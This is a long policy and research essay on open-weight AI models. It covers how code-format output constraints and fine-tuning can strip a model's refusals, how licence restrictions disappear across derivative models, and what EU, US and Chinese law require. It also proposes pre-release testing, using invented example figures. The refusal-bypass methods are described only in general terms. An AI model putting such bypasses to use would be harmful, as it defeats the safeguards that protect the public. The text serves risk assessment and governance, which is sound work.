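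A clear warning from the developer moves much of the responsibility to the builder. A developer that had measured the problem and kept quiet would deserve more of the blame than a builder that had no reason to suspect it. If neither had looked for the problem, both were somewhat careless, but the developer has less excuse because it has more expertise and its silence affects every builder that uses the model.

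The builder could still have tested the finished product, with its own settings switched on, against a published set of requests that a coding assistant ought to decline, which doesn't require understanding decoding. Public tools have also become easier to find. On 1 December 2026, NVIDIA released Model Risk Bench, a set of shared tests and fixes that it developed with Microsoft and other partners, as Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models* reported. The article mentions no test with an output constraint on, so a builder would have to make sure that the tests run under its own settings. A builder that shipped its product in September can't be faulted for not using Model Risk Bench.

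The October guidance would have helped this builder only in part. Checking the file's signature would have revealed nothing, since the weights were genuine. Help Net Security reports that Microsoft and NVIDIA name fine-tuning, merging and compression as changes that can weaken a model's protections while leaving its performance intact, but its account doesn't mention output constraints. An output filter might have caught the ransom program even though the builder had never heard of this weakness, which is a good argument for placing a general duty on builders. Mazin Gilbert, who heads the Agentic AI Foundation, similarly says in Cybernews' *Open models promise cheaper AI. But can they keep it secure?* that a business must make sure the whole system it deploys is secure.

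Once somebody reports the problem, a builder can no longer plead ignorance, and leaving the product unchanged is reckless. The developer could copy the process Buytaert describes at Drupal. Drupal's security team keeps a reported flaw private while it prepares a fix, then publishes an advisory telling site owners to upgrade. These advisories help only the site owners who see them, and a warning about an open-weight model may have to reach people who downloaded a stranger's modified copy.

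### Do licence restrictions survive in later copies?

Some developers try to pass responsibility to downstream users through a licence that forbids harmful uses, but most don't. Of the 500 leading models examined in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026), 61.4% used permissive open-source licences, and 17.8% used custom licences that included an acceptable use policy. Google's Gemma models, another 3.4%, had a separate use policy. Licences such as MIT and Apache 2.0 can't forbid particular uses, because the accepted definition of open source rules out such restrictions. In *Unlocking the Weights* (2026), the law firm Cooley treats the licence as the first legal issue for many organisations considering an open-weight model, and notes that these licences are increasingly customised.

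*Apertus 1.5* (2026) combines the two. It releases its weights under Apache 2.0, but users must agree to an acceptable-use policy before downloading them from Hugging Face, which records the agreement. This record is good evidence of what the first user knew, but someone who gets a re-uploaded copy from elsewhere may never see the policy.

In *A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026) measured how often such restrictions stay visible. They collected the public records of 2,142,823 models on Hugging Face in October 2025 and identified 1,033,781 links between a model and one derived from it, for instance by fine-tuning, merging or compression. From these they picked 1,916 original models whose licences restricted harmful uses, and traced 133,812 descendants through up to ten steps. An automated classifier checked the licences for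 restrictions. On a sample of 200 that a human annotator and a language model had also coded, 96% of the licences it flagged contained restrictions, and it found 91% of the licences that had them.

The share of descendants with a visible restriction halved every 1.31 steps. If $h$ is the number of steps from the original, the fitted share falls in proportion to

$$2^{-h/1.31}$$

so each step keeps about 59% of what the previous one had, and three steps keep about 20%. Xu and colleagues also asked how often the public record held enough evidence to settle whether a restriction applied. It did for only 38% of models one step from the original. The figure moved above and below half over the next three steps, then fell to 26% at step six and 9% at step seven. Missing licences caused much of the loss, but some descendants carried a more permissive licence than their parent.

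For comparison, Xu and colleagues followed strict licences through PyPI, the main public collection of Python packages. On a scale from 0 to 1, average strictness fell from 1.00 to 0.42 over two steps, then stayed between 0.30 and 0.42 for the next three. Python packages list their dependencies in a form software can read. A fine-tuned model inherits its parent model's abilities through the weights, but the restriction carries over only if somebody writes it down again.

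The study covers one site at one time, and it measures whether people can see a restriction, not whether it still binds them. A visible licence would not have stopped the criminal in the clinic case, so the results matter more for honest builders. A builder that picks a third-generation copy may have had no fair notice of the original terms, which would shift some of the blame to whoever dropped them. Xu and colleagues didn't study safety warnings, but developers usually put these in the same model descriptions, so a warning about output constraints would probably disappear in much the same way.

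Distributors could help prevent licence restrictions from being lost. Xu and colleagues simulated a rule under which models without a licence inherit one from their ancestors. It made no difference when the site enforced it on fewer than half of those models, partly because many families had no licence to inherit. They also simulated a rule that gives every such model a definite licence status, restrictive by default. With 75% enforcement, four in five descendants became impossible to assess after about twenty steps on average, rather than seven, though the estimates varied widely. Only the site that distributes the models can impose such a rule, so Hugging Face has some responsibility for lost restrictions even on models it had no part in making. NVIDIA expects to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion, according to Infosecurity Magazine. If it does, it would take on that responsibility in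 addition to its own as a host.

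## What does the law ask of each party?

A law has to specify who owes a duty and what triggers it. EU law mostly imposes duties on whoever places a model or product on the market. US state laws apply to whoever trained a very large model, while American and Chinese export controls apply when technology crosses a border. Each trigger covers only some of the parties to an open-weight release.

### What the EU asks of developers

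The EU's AI Act puts its main duties for models on the "provider", meaning whoever develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under their own name. The provider can be based anywhere and doesn't have to charge for the model. Under the European Commission's interpretation in *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), uploading weights to a public site counts as placing the model on the market, and the provider is the company that developed and uploaded the model, not the site.

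The duties cover general-purpose models. As a rule of thumb, the Commission includes any model that can generate language and took more than $10^{23}$ floating-point operations (FLOP, basic arithmetic steps) to train. It allows exceptions for models that can do only a narrow range of tasks. A model that could only complete code might qualify, but most leading code models do much more.

According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a provider must:

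- keep technical documentation for the authorities
- give documentation to companies that build the model into their products
- appoint a representative in the EU, if it is based elsewhere
- adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law
- publish a summary of the training content

Providers of open-source models can be exempt from the first three. An exempt developer need not produce the document in which it would most naturally warn product builders about output constraints, but it must still publish information on the model's use, including its limitations and, where applicable, the right configuration for intended uses. If a developer knows that ordinary code-format constraints weaken its model's refusals, that seems to be a limitation it should disclose.

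To qualify for the exemption, a developer must release the weights publicly under a licence that lets anyone access, use, modify and redistribute the model, and can't charge for any of this. DeepSeek's MIT licence qualifies, but Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 probably doesn't. It requires large hosts to make a separate agreement, and the European Commission (2025) lists separate commercial licences for specific uses among its examples of disqualifying terms. Developers may still verify who is downloading the model, or forbid uses that pose a significant risk to public safety, if these restrictions are proportionate and don't discriminate unfairly.

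### Models with systemic risk

The exemption does not apply to a model with "systemic risk", which the Act defines as a risk specific to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training used more than $10^{25}$ FLOP. The Commission can also designate a model below this threshold. A provider whose model crosses the threshold must notify the Commission within two weeks, test the model adversarially, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

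Some open-weight developers are near or above the EU's compute threshold. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) cites Epoch AI estimates that put the most heavily trained Chinese models at roughly $2 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, twice the threshold.

The Commission says that developers can't rely on existing or planned mitigations to have a model classified as free of systemic risk, although mitigations do count towards the duty to reduce that risk. A model whose capabilities put it in the systemic-risk category therefore stays there even if it refuses every harmful request in testing.

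Providers of general-purpose AI (GPAI) can show compliance by following the European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025). Its safety and security chapter applies to models with systemic risk and calls for safeguards that are robust enough against jailbreaking and fine-tuning attacks, given how the developer releases the model. An output constraint that defeats refusals is a jailbreak in this sense, so a signatory planning an open release would have good reason to consider it. In a document on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the chapter's drafters wrote that they had assumed only about 5 to 15 providers would have these duties.

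Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission can also order a provider to recall a model, but a recall can't delete copies people have already downloaded.

### When does a modifier become a provider?

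The AI Act doesn't say when someone who modifies another company's model becomes the provider of the result. The Commission's guidelines supply a general test and a numerical guide. Under the general test, a modifier becomes a provider only if the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The numerical guide compares the computing power used for the modification with that used to train the original:

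$$C_{\text{modification}} > \tfrac{1}{3}\, C_{\text{original}}$$

The Commission approximates training compute for many large language models as $C \approx 6PD$, where $P$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens. Further training leaves $P$ unchanged, so the guide amounts to whether the modifier used more than a third as many tokens as the developer did.

This threshold is very high. O'Brien and colleagues trained their filtered models on 550 billion tokens, so a modifier would need to train on more than 183 billion to meet it. Their longest attempt to retrain the missing knowledge into a model used about 300 million tokens, or 0.05% of the original. Removing refusals usually takes even fewer, so somebody could do that and publish the altered weights while staying far below the threshold.

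If the modifier can't find out or estimate the original model's training compute, the Commission uses a threshold of a third of $10^{25}$ FLOP for models with systemic risk and a third of $10^{23}$ FLOP for others. The law firm Orrick notes in *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) that the Commission wrote these tests to fill a gap in the Act. The tests aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

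### Could a change of decoding meet the test?

A host might switch on a code-format constraint and find that the model now complies with requests it used to refuse. Whether this makes the host a provider depends first on whether it has modified the model. The Commission calls fine-tuning "one way" of modifying a model, which leaves room for others, but says that modifications "typically" involve training on more data. A constraint doesn't change the weights. The Commission also mentions configuration among the information people need to use a model, which suggests that configuration is separate from the model itself. The more natural reading is that the host has changed the system around the model.

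Even if a regulator called a decoding constraint a modification, the amount of computing counted under the Commission's numerical guide would still be zero. For models without systemic risk, the Commission counts only computing that directly contributes to updating the parameters, and a constraint doesn't update any. For models with systemic risk, it counts more, including the generation of some training data, but only for activities that improve the model before deployment. Preparing a grammar takes some computing power, but far less than a third of what training takes.

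The compute used to run the model can't sensibly count either, because a busy host would then become a provider merely by serving enough customers, which nobody could have intended. A model that uses 100 billion parameters at a time needs roughly $2 \times 10^{11}$ FLOP to generate one token. If its training took $10^{25}$ FLOP, a host would have used a third of that compute after generating about 17 trillion tokens.

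The numerical guide is only indicative, though, so the general test still matters. A constraint can't make a model more general or give it new abilities, so the only serious argument that it meets the test concerns systemic risk. If a model could give real help with large cyberattacks and a constraint reliably stopped it from refusing, the danger to the public would increase even though the model's capabilities stayed the same.

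I don't think the argument succeeds, for a reason the Commission itself gives.

It makes a modifier responsible partly because the original provider "cannot reasonably foresee" how such a change would affect systemic risk. A developer can foresee that people will ask a code model for valid code, and Zhang, Lu and Li published the effect on refusals in June 2026. The risk therefore belongs in the original developer's own assessment. The general test also supports this conclusion, because a modifier becomes a provider "only if" there is a significant change, which makes the change necessary but not sufficient.

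Someone who runs a private copy for personal use has a further argument against being treated as a provider, since they place nothing on the market. Only a host, a product builder or another business could plausibly become a provider by changing the decoding. Even then, outside the systemic-risk category, the duties would cover only the modification. The new provider would document the decoding constraint and would have no training data to summarise.

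### EU rules for products and the people who use them

A product builder is usually responsible for an AI system, the finished software that contains a model. The AI Act's heaviest duties for systems apply to "high-risk" uses, such as screening job applicants or controlling critical infrastructure, and have yet to take effect. An ordinary coding assistant isn't high-risk. But CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) points out that someone whose modification results in a high-risk system may become its new provider.

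A change to a system is a "substantial modification" if the original provider didn't plan for it in its conformity assessment (the check that a system meets the Act's requirements) and it affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. This test doesn't involve training compute. A new output constraint could meet it in a system that is already high-risk, for example if the constraint stopped the system from reporting that it couldn't answer safely.

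The new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, also treats software as a product. It lets injured people claim compensation for harm from a defective product without proving negligence. It exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A volunteer who publishes weights is therefore exempt, but it is less clear whether the exemption covers a company that publishes weights for free while selling access to the same model.

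If a builder puts exempt open-source software into a commercial product, the builder is liable for defects in that software and the volunteer isn't. A person who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control and then supplies it counts as the manufacturer too. Where product safety rules set no threshold of their own, a modification is substantial if it meets two conditions:

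- it changes the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer's initial risk assessment didn't foresee
- it creates a new hazard, changes the nature of the hazard or increases the risk

A change to decoding could meet both conditions. But a builder's output constraint is harder to call unforeseen the more carefully the developer assessed such constraints in advance. The builder would often be liable anyway, as the manufacturer of its own product.

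In the clinic example, the clinic couldn't claim under the Directive for its locked records, because the Directive compensates only individuals and doesn't cover data used for professional purposes. A patient whose health suffered because of the delay might have a claim, but would have to show that the coding assistant was defective and that the defect caused the injury. The criminal's involvement wouldn't by itself reduce the builder's liability, but a court might doubt that failing to refuse a criminal makes a product defective.

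### Voluntary review and state laws in the United States

The White House's voluntary framework for reviewing advanced models apparently exempts open-weight models. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) report the exemption in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, citing three unnamed people familiar with the policy. These people said the review would focus on the cybersecurity risks of leading US developers' top products. The policy follows an executive order of 2 June, but the White House had not published the framework when the article appeared on 5 August.

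MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, reads the exemption as covering both Chinese and American models. He objects that Meta planned to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2 and so could avoid the scrutiny a closed version would get. He also doubts that the framework is truly voluntary, because the government could threaten uncooperative companies with export controls.

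Defenders of the exemption reply that reviewing an open model's safeguards is pointless when users can remove them. MacCarthy answers that people can fine-tune away a closed model's safeguards too. This is a weak answer, because a company that sells fine-tuning can monitor and withdraw it. But the defenders' objection applies only to reviews of safeguards. If a review measured what a model could do for an attacker, its findings would still hold after release.

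California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, has applied since 1 January 2026. It covers developers that train a model with more than $10^{26}$ FLOP, counting later fine-tuning. They must publish a report when they deploy a new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents, generally within 15 days. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. Deploying a model includes making it available for others to copy or modify, so publishing weights counts as deployment.

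The threshold excludes many open-weight models. ChinaTalk reports that no Chinese model released by 20 October 2026 was estimated to have reached $10^{26}$ FLOP. The law applies to the developer that used, or intends to use, that much computing power, so using a model above the threshold doesn't by itself bring a host or builder under the law. New York's RAISE Act takes a similar approach from 1 January 2027 and allows 72 hours to report a safety incident.

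### What can American export controls still reach?

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export two closed models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, to any foreign person, even one inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). According to an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog, the order did not settle the old question of whether a company exports anything when a person abroad sends a prompt and receives an answer.

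Published weights are harder to control. The regulations exclude "published" information, which according to Lawfare must meet specific criteria, including being generally available to the public. *The Open Weight Paradox* quotes a January 2025 rule on the weights of very large models that explicitly made the same exception for any "published" model. The government rescinded that rule in May 2025. The day after the June order, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence, and Lawfare notes that the company marketed it as a model any business could download and run on its own hardware.

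Khawam argues that export controls can still work after publication, but only if they target the right chokepoints. MacCarthy identifies some possible chokepoints for a wider ban on dangerous models. Most people get weights from a site such as Hugging Face and run large models on servers rented from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and US law can reach all of these companies. A ban would make a large model less convenient to obtain, but it would do little about a small model that somebody has already saved. It would also take the model away from honest users, who are more likely to obey the ban.

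Export rules may apply to a model's output even when its weights are public. Just Security argues that leading models can probably generate technical information that these rules already control. If so, a host that sends such an answer to a customer abroad, or a user who forwards it, could be exporting controlled information. The legal question would be about the answer's content, regardless of the decoding settings.

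### China's draft export catalogue

China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) and Ministry of Science and Technology proposed their own controls on 16 October 2026. MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号 就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》公开征求意见并对相关技术出口实施临时登记管理* (2026) would add 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to China's catalogue of banned and restricted exports. The public could comment until 15 November. Two days later, Ding and Anderson still described the ban as a proposal, although some Chinese developers had already begun reducing their models' offensive skills.

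Two entries in China's draft export catalogue bear directly on code models. The draft would ban exports of technology for generating and mutating malicious code with AI, and would require a licence for technology that uses AI to find vulnerabilities (谢 and 黄, 2026, *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*). The commerce ministry's spokesperson didn't say whether the ban would cover a general code model that can also write malware. This matters because open-source releases of restricted AI technology would qualify for automatic licences, while banned technology couldn't be exported at all.

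A third group of controls covers the core technology of large models, including their weights. ChinaTalk reads the draft as applying to any model that meets one of three criteria: $10^{26}$ FLOP of training, two trillion parameters, or a world top-ten ranking on measures such as performance, usage or safety. Kimi K3 meets the parameter criterion. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) describes a narrower rule, under which a model must also have been trained on "important data", a Chinese legal category for information that could harm national security or the economy if it leaked.

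How a company supplies a covered model abroad would decide what it has to do:

| Activity | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Publishing weights for the first time | Automatic licence |
| Using weights that are already public | Outside the controls |
| Installing a restricted model on servers abroad | Licence; automatic if the servers are the company's own cloud |
| Selling access through an API, app or website | Outside the controls |
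| Supplying a lightweight version that runs on the user's device | Outside the controls |

The draft is therefore less strict about hosted access than the US was about Anthropic's in June. The ministry's stated test is whether restricted technology moves from China to another country. A developer or builder in China could owe a duty, but a foreign user who downloads public weights and adds a constraint would not.

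One part of the announcement, a registration requirement, has been in force since 16 October. Exporters must register before they export any of the listed technologies, and the requirement also covers exports that had begun but weren't complete. The listed cases include licensing Chinese technology for use abroad, which could describe a public licence on downloadable weights. The registration form also has a question about exports made without a contract, which ChinaTalk suggests may refer to open-sourcing. ITHome's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026) quotes the ministry as saying that exporters must judge for themselves whether they need to register.

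China's Interim Measures for Generative AI Services have applied since 2023 to companies that offer generative AI to the public there. These companies must stop generating illegal content when they find it, and must warn, restrict or suspend users who break the law with the service. The duties apply to hosts and product builders, including those that work through an API, whichever decoding settings a customer chose.

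### Someone who changes only how a model runs

None of these laws singles out decoding. The table shows what triggers each one and whether a new output constraint could do so.

| Rule | Trigger | Could a decoding change alone trigger it? |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, models | Placing a model on the market, or significantly changing one | Almost certainly not |
| AI Act, high-risk systems | An unplanned change that affects compliance or purpose | Possibly |
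| Product Liability Directive | Supplying a defective product, or one that the supplier has substantially modified | Possibly, for a business |
| California's SB 53 | Training above $10^{26}$ FLOP | No |
| US export controls | Exporting controlled technology or information | No |
| China's draft catalogue | Moving restricted technology out of China | No |

A private user who breaks into a computer or demands a ransom still commits a crime. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and the EU's directive on attacks against information systems cover such attacks whether or not the attacker used a model to write the program. The EU directive also requires member states to criminalise making tools designed primarily for attacks, if the maker intends them for that use. These laws punish what people do with the output, usually after the harm is done, and require nothing of an honest builder who weakened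 a model's refusals by accident.

*On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) warns that rules for original developers can become ineffective when others compromise a model's safety features. It considers placing duties directly on downstream developers, defined as people who fine-tune or otherwise modify a model. A law with that definition could fail to cover people who only constrain a model's output if courts read "modify" as changing the weights. Lawmakers could avoid this problem by placing the duty on anyone who supplies a model or product with particular settings. This would cover hosts and builders, and no one would have to decide whether the model itself had changed.

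## What should be tested before weights are released?

A refusal test measures one configuration, meaning the weights together with the settings, output constraints and software that run them. If $r(c)$ is the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer under configuration $c$, and $c_0$ is the developer's own configuration, the test estimates $r(c_0)$. The decision to publish the weights depends on something closer to

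$$\max_{c \in C} r(c)$$

where $C$ contains every configuration open to users. This maximum can't be lower than $r(c_0)$ and may be much higher.

With public weights, $C$ includes every grammar anyone can write and every altered copy of the model, so nobody can test all of it. Tse and colleagues likewise say that developers must consider a range of possible versions of a model instead of a single system. They add that ordinary tests, based on inputs and outputs, give only a lower bound on the worst a model can do. Worst-case testing avoids searching through configurations by assuming that the safeguards have failed and measuring what the model can do without them.

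### How much testing is proportionate?

Casper and colleagues point out that worst-case tests are expensive, partly because fine-tuning needs computing power. Spending millions of dollars on them would make little sense for a small model that only completes lines of code. Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026), in *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*, weigh what an evaluation would reveal against the burden it imposes.

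*Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) argues that existing evaluation practices, largely designed for closed models, fail to account for the distinct risks of open-weight ones. The paper reviews 37 families of open-weight models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. Only one family met all the criteria labelled PE1 to PE4, and most met none. A missed criterion leaves outsiders with less evidence about whether a model is dangerous, but doesn't show that it is.

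Tse and colleagues set out what they would ask for at each level of capability:

| Capability compared with leading closed models | Evaluation and follow-up |
|---|---|
| Above them | The most intensive testing before release, an outside audit and continuous monitoring afterwards |
| Level with them | Standardised tests and shared safety guidance |
| Well below them | Simplified tests, with self-governance by the community and industry |

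These tiers are hard to apply to the strongest open-weight models, which are often several months behind the best closed ones and so neither level with them nor clearly "well below" them. An open-weight model can also drop to a lower tier when closed models improve, without becoming any less useful to an attacker. The framework partly addresses this by also setting absolute limits, called red lines.

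A developer has to know roughly how capable its model is before choosing a tier, so even the lightest plan needs some measurement without safeguards. Tse and colleagues also want developers to retest after a material change in the training data, training methods, architecture, tools or form of release. For a code model, it would also be sensible to retest after adding support for a new output format.

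### OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss

The main precedent for worst-case testing is OpenAI's study of gpt-oss-120b, published when it released the weights in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) observed that developers had estimated the harm from recent open-weight releases by reporting how often the models refused unsafe prompts. Refusal rates describe only the version the developer released. The researchers asked how capable a determined attacker could make gpt-oss, and whether that would exceed what people could already get elsewhere.

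OpenAI's researchers played the role of an attacker with technical expertise and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, enough to train an existing model much further but not to build a similar one from scratch. They produced versions of gpt-oss that almost never refused and trained them to be as capable as possible in biology or cybersecurity. OpenAI didn't publish those versions.

The researchers compared against OpenAI's closed model o3 and three open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. They also compared against the "High" level in the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy on severe risks. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives novices meaningful extra help in creating known biological threats. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below that level.

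| Test | Worst-case gpt-oss against o3 | Worst-case gpt-oss against open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Unwritten laboratory knowledge | One point better | About equal to Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in published lab protocols | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Long answers on biological threats | Worse | Within the margin of error of all three |
| Troubleshooting unpublished lab protocols | Worse | Significantly better |
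| Professional-level hacking exercises | Worse | Not compared |
| Simulated networks, without hints | Both scored zero | Not compared |

On the long-answer biology test, the ordinary gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer, while the worst-case version beat the human expert baseline of about 20%. A refusal test would have correctly counted the zero as a success for default use, but it would have missed the capability that the worst-case version showed.

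Removing refusals made no difference on the cybersecurity tests, because the ordinary gpt-oss never refused them. Extra training raised its scores on the professional exercises slightly, but within the margin of error. Most failures came from weaknesses in carrying out long tasks, such as poor use of time and tools. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per exercise to solve 75% of the professional set. A well-funded attacker could make that many attempts offline on a copy of the software, but doing so on a live system would risk discovery.

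SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, ran four more biology tests with OpenAI. On average, the worst-case versions did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with web browsing. Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out too late for these tests. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the worst-case testing and concluded that the model had not reached High in either subject, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

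Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add slightly to the biological capability already available, and that the marginal risk was small. The results contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

OpenAI wanted to release the model it was assessing, so the direction of any bias matters. The researchers gave the extra training to gpt-oss but not to the rival open-weight models. This understates what the rivals could do and overstates how much gpt-oss added, which strengthens the finding that the marginal risk was small. The finding that gpt-oss stayed below the High capability threshold is less secure, because Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that larger training sets and better tools might have brought out more capability.

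The study's attacker worked mainly by changing the weights, but the results are also relevant to decoding, because a model that almost never refuses has almost no refusals left for an output constraint to weaken. If the worst-case results justified releasing gpt-oss, learning that a code-format constraint weakens its refusals wouldn't overturn that decision, though it would matter to anyone building a product with the model.

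### How newer models have changed the comparison

The comparison models from August 2025 are now a poor baseline, because almost any leading open-weight model would look like a large advance over Kimi K2 or DeepSeek R1. According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on a general capability index since January 2026. AISI found that GLM-5.2 performed about as well on short cyber tasks as Opus 4.6, a far stronger model than o3.

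In OpenAI's study, no model could complete a simulated network without hints. Kimi K3 has since done so once, on AISI's network. The networks differ, so the two results don't establish a trend, but models no longer fail every cyber test. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 report in which GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users had received the fixes.

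Small increases in risk can also add up as the baseline gets stronger, which is why Wallace and colleagues advised developers to consider absolute risk as well as marginal risk. A developer repeating the study today should therefore compare its model with both the best current open-weight models and a fixed standard such as High.

### How much do refusals hide?

OpenAI studied one model closely. *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, from the research group FAR.AI, compared models of different sizes. Its "safety gap" is the difference between what a model will do for a misuser with its safeguards intact and what it will do without them. Measuring this directly would require realistic dangerous requests with expert answers, and publishing such a set would itself be risky. The researchers multiplied two simpler measures instead:

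$$E = \text{accuracy} \times \text{compliance}, \qquad \text{safety gap} = E_{\text{without}} - E_{\text{with}}$$

Accuracy is the share of multiple-choice questions on a weapons-related subject that the model gets right. Compliance is the share of openly dangerous requests that it answers.

The main results cover biology and the Llama-3 models, which range from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. Most of the models complied with fewer than 5% of dangerous requests with safeguards, but with up to 95% without them. Accuracy was nearly the same in both cases, which suggests that the safeguards had suppressed the models' answers but left their knowledge in place. Accuracy rose with model size, from about 55% for the smallest model to about 85% for the largest.

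Suppose both of these models comply with 5% of requests with safeguards and 95% without. The small model's gap is then 0.55 × 0.90, or about 0.50, and the large model's is 0.85 × 0.90, or about 0.77. With safeguards intact, $E$ is 0.03 for the small model and 0.04 for the large one, so a developer that tested only the protected versions would see almost no difference between them, even though the large model is 405 times the size of the small one.

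The gap also grew with size in the Qwen-2.5 family, from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. Two families are too few to establish a rule, and both are several generations old. Multiplying the measures could also overstate the danger if a model that does well on harmless questions does worse on harmful ones. The accuracy scores for small models are probably too high, because O'Brien and colleagues found that picking the longest answer to these biology questions beats guessing. If so, the true gap grows faster with size than the measured one.

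### A test plan with three conditions

Builders and developers need different facts about a model, and a test plan can supply both by running the same requests under three conditions.

| Condition | What the developer tests | What the result is for |
|---|---|---|
| Default use | The recommended settings, with free text | Telling product builders what to expect if they change nothing |
| Supported formats | Every output format that the developer documents, such as JSON, tool calls or code only | Telling builders whether they can rely on refusals in those formats |
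| Safeguards absent | A version that doesn't refuse | Deciding whether and how to release the weights |

The supported-formats test covers the formats honest builders are likely to use. Testers don't need to search for the constraint that weakens refusals most. That search would take longer and produce a result too dangerous to publish. Developers should also take some care when publishing results for ordinary formats. They can warn all builders that refusals are unreliable in structured output while keeping the exact prompts and per-format results private.

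The developer may be able to test without safeguards by using a version of the model saved before refusal training. It should run this version in the supported formats, both with and without a constraint, and use the higher result, because a suitable constraint can help a small model write code that runs. For a model near the frontier, the developer should add the kind of training that OpenAI gave gpt-oss, because a version that merely doesn't refuse may be less capable than one an attacker has improved.

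In all three conditions, testers should run the generated code in an isolated environment and count only programs that work. They should also include legitimate security tasks. Otherwise, a developer could improve its results by making the model refuse anything that mentions a password.

### An example with 500 requests

The figures in this example are invented. A developer sends 500 harmful coding requests to its model once under each condition and counts the working harmful programs. Each count comes with a 95% interval, calculated here by Wilson's method, which works better than the usual textbook formula when a rate is close to zero:

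$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

Here $\hat p$ is the observed rate, $n = 500$ and $z = 1.96$.

| Condition | Working harmful programs | Rate | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default use | 10 | 2% | 1.1% to 3.6% |
| Supported formats | 100 | 20% | 16.7% to 23.7% |
| Safeguards absent | 150 | 30% | 26.1% to 34.2% |

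The developer can use the 2% figure to claim that requests like these rarely produce working harmful code under its recommended settings. The figure doesn't support the same claim about the released model in general, because users may choose other settings.

Given the 20% figure, builders should not rely on refusals when a product requires one of the supported formats. They should add an output filter and test the finished product. The developer has good reason to warn builders and try to fix the weakness before release.

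The 30% estimates how often the model can complete these tasks in one attempt when refusals don't get in the way. Most of the other 70% are presumably beyond its ability, at least on a first try. This is the figure to compare with existing open-weight models, tested on the same requests without their safeguards. If the best of them scores 29%, the release adds little on this measure. If it scores 12%, the release adds a good deal. (What a developer should do in each case is a matter for the release decision.)

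Refusals prevent 28 of the 30 percentage points in default use but only 10 in the supported formats. Suppose further training cuts the supported-formats rate from 20% to 5%. This helps product builders a great deal, but the rate with refusals removed is still 30%. The training doesn't hinder someone who plans to remove the refusals from a private copy, so it shouldn't make the developer more willing to publish the weights of a model that is too capable.

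Using the same requests in every condition also makes comparisons more precise. Suppose that, of 500 requests, 70 produced harmful programs only without safeguards and 20 did so only in a supported format. The difference is 10 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 6.4 to 13.6 points. With a separate set of 500 requests for each condition, the interval would have been about 4.7 to 15.3 points.

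### What the intervals leave out

These intervals cover only chance variation, on the assumption that the 500 requests are independent. A test set might instead contain 50 scenarios, each worded in ten ways. If $m$ is the number of wordings and $\rho$ is how strongly their results are correlated, the effective number of requests is

$$n_{\text{effective}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

With $m = 10$ and $\rho = 0.3$, the 500 requests give about as much information as 135 independent ones, so the margin of error around the 20% grows from about 3.5 percentage points to nearly 7.

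Automated graders also introduce errors. If a grader wrongly flags 2% of harmless answers, it will report about ten harmful programs in 500 even when the model has produced none. That could account for the whole default-use result, though it would hardly affect the 30% result. With structured output, a grader may also miss a refusal inside one field of a completed JSON record. People should check all ten flagged programs by hand, along with a sample of the answers the grader passed.

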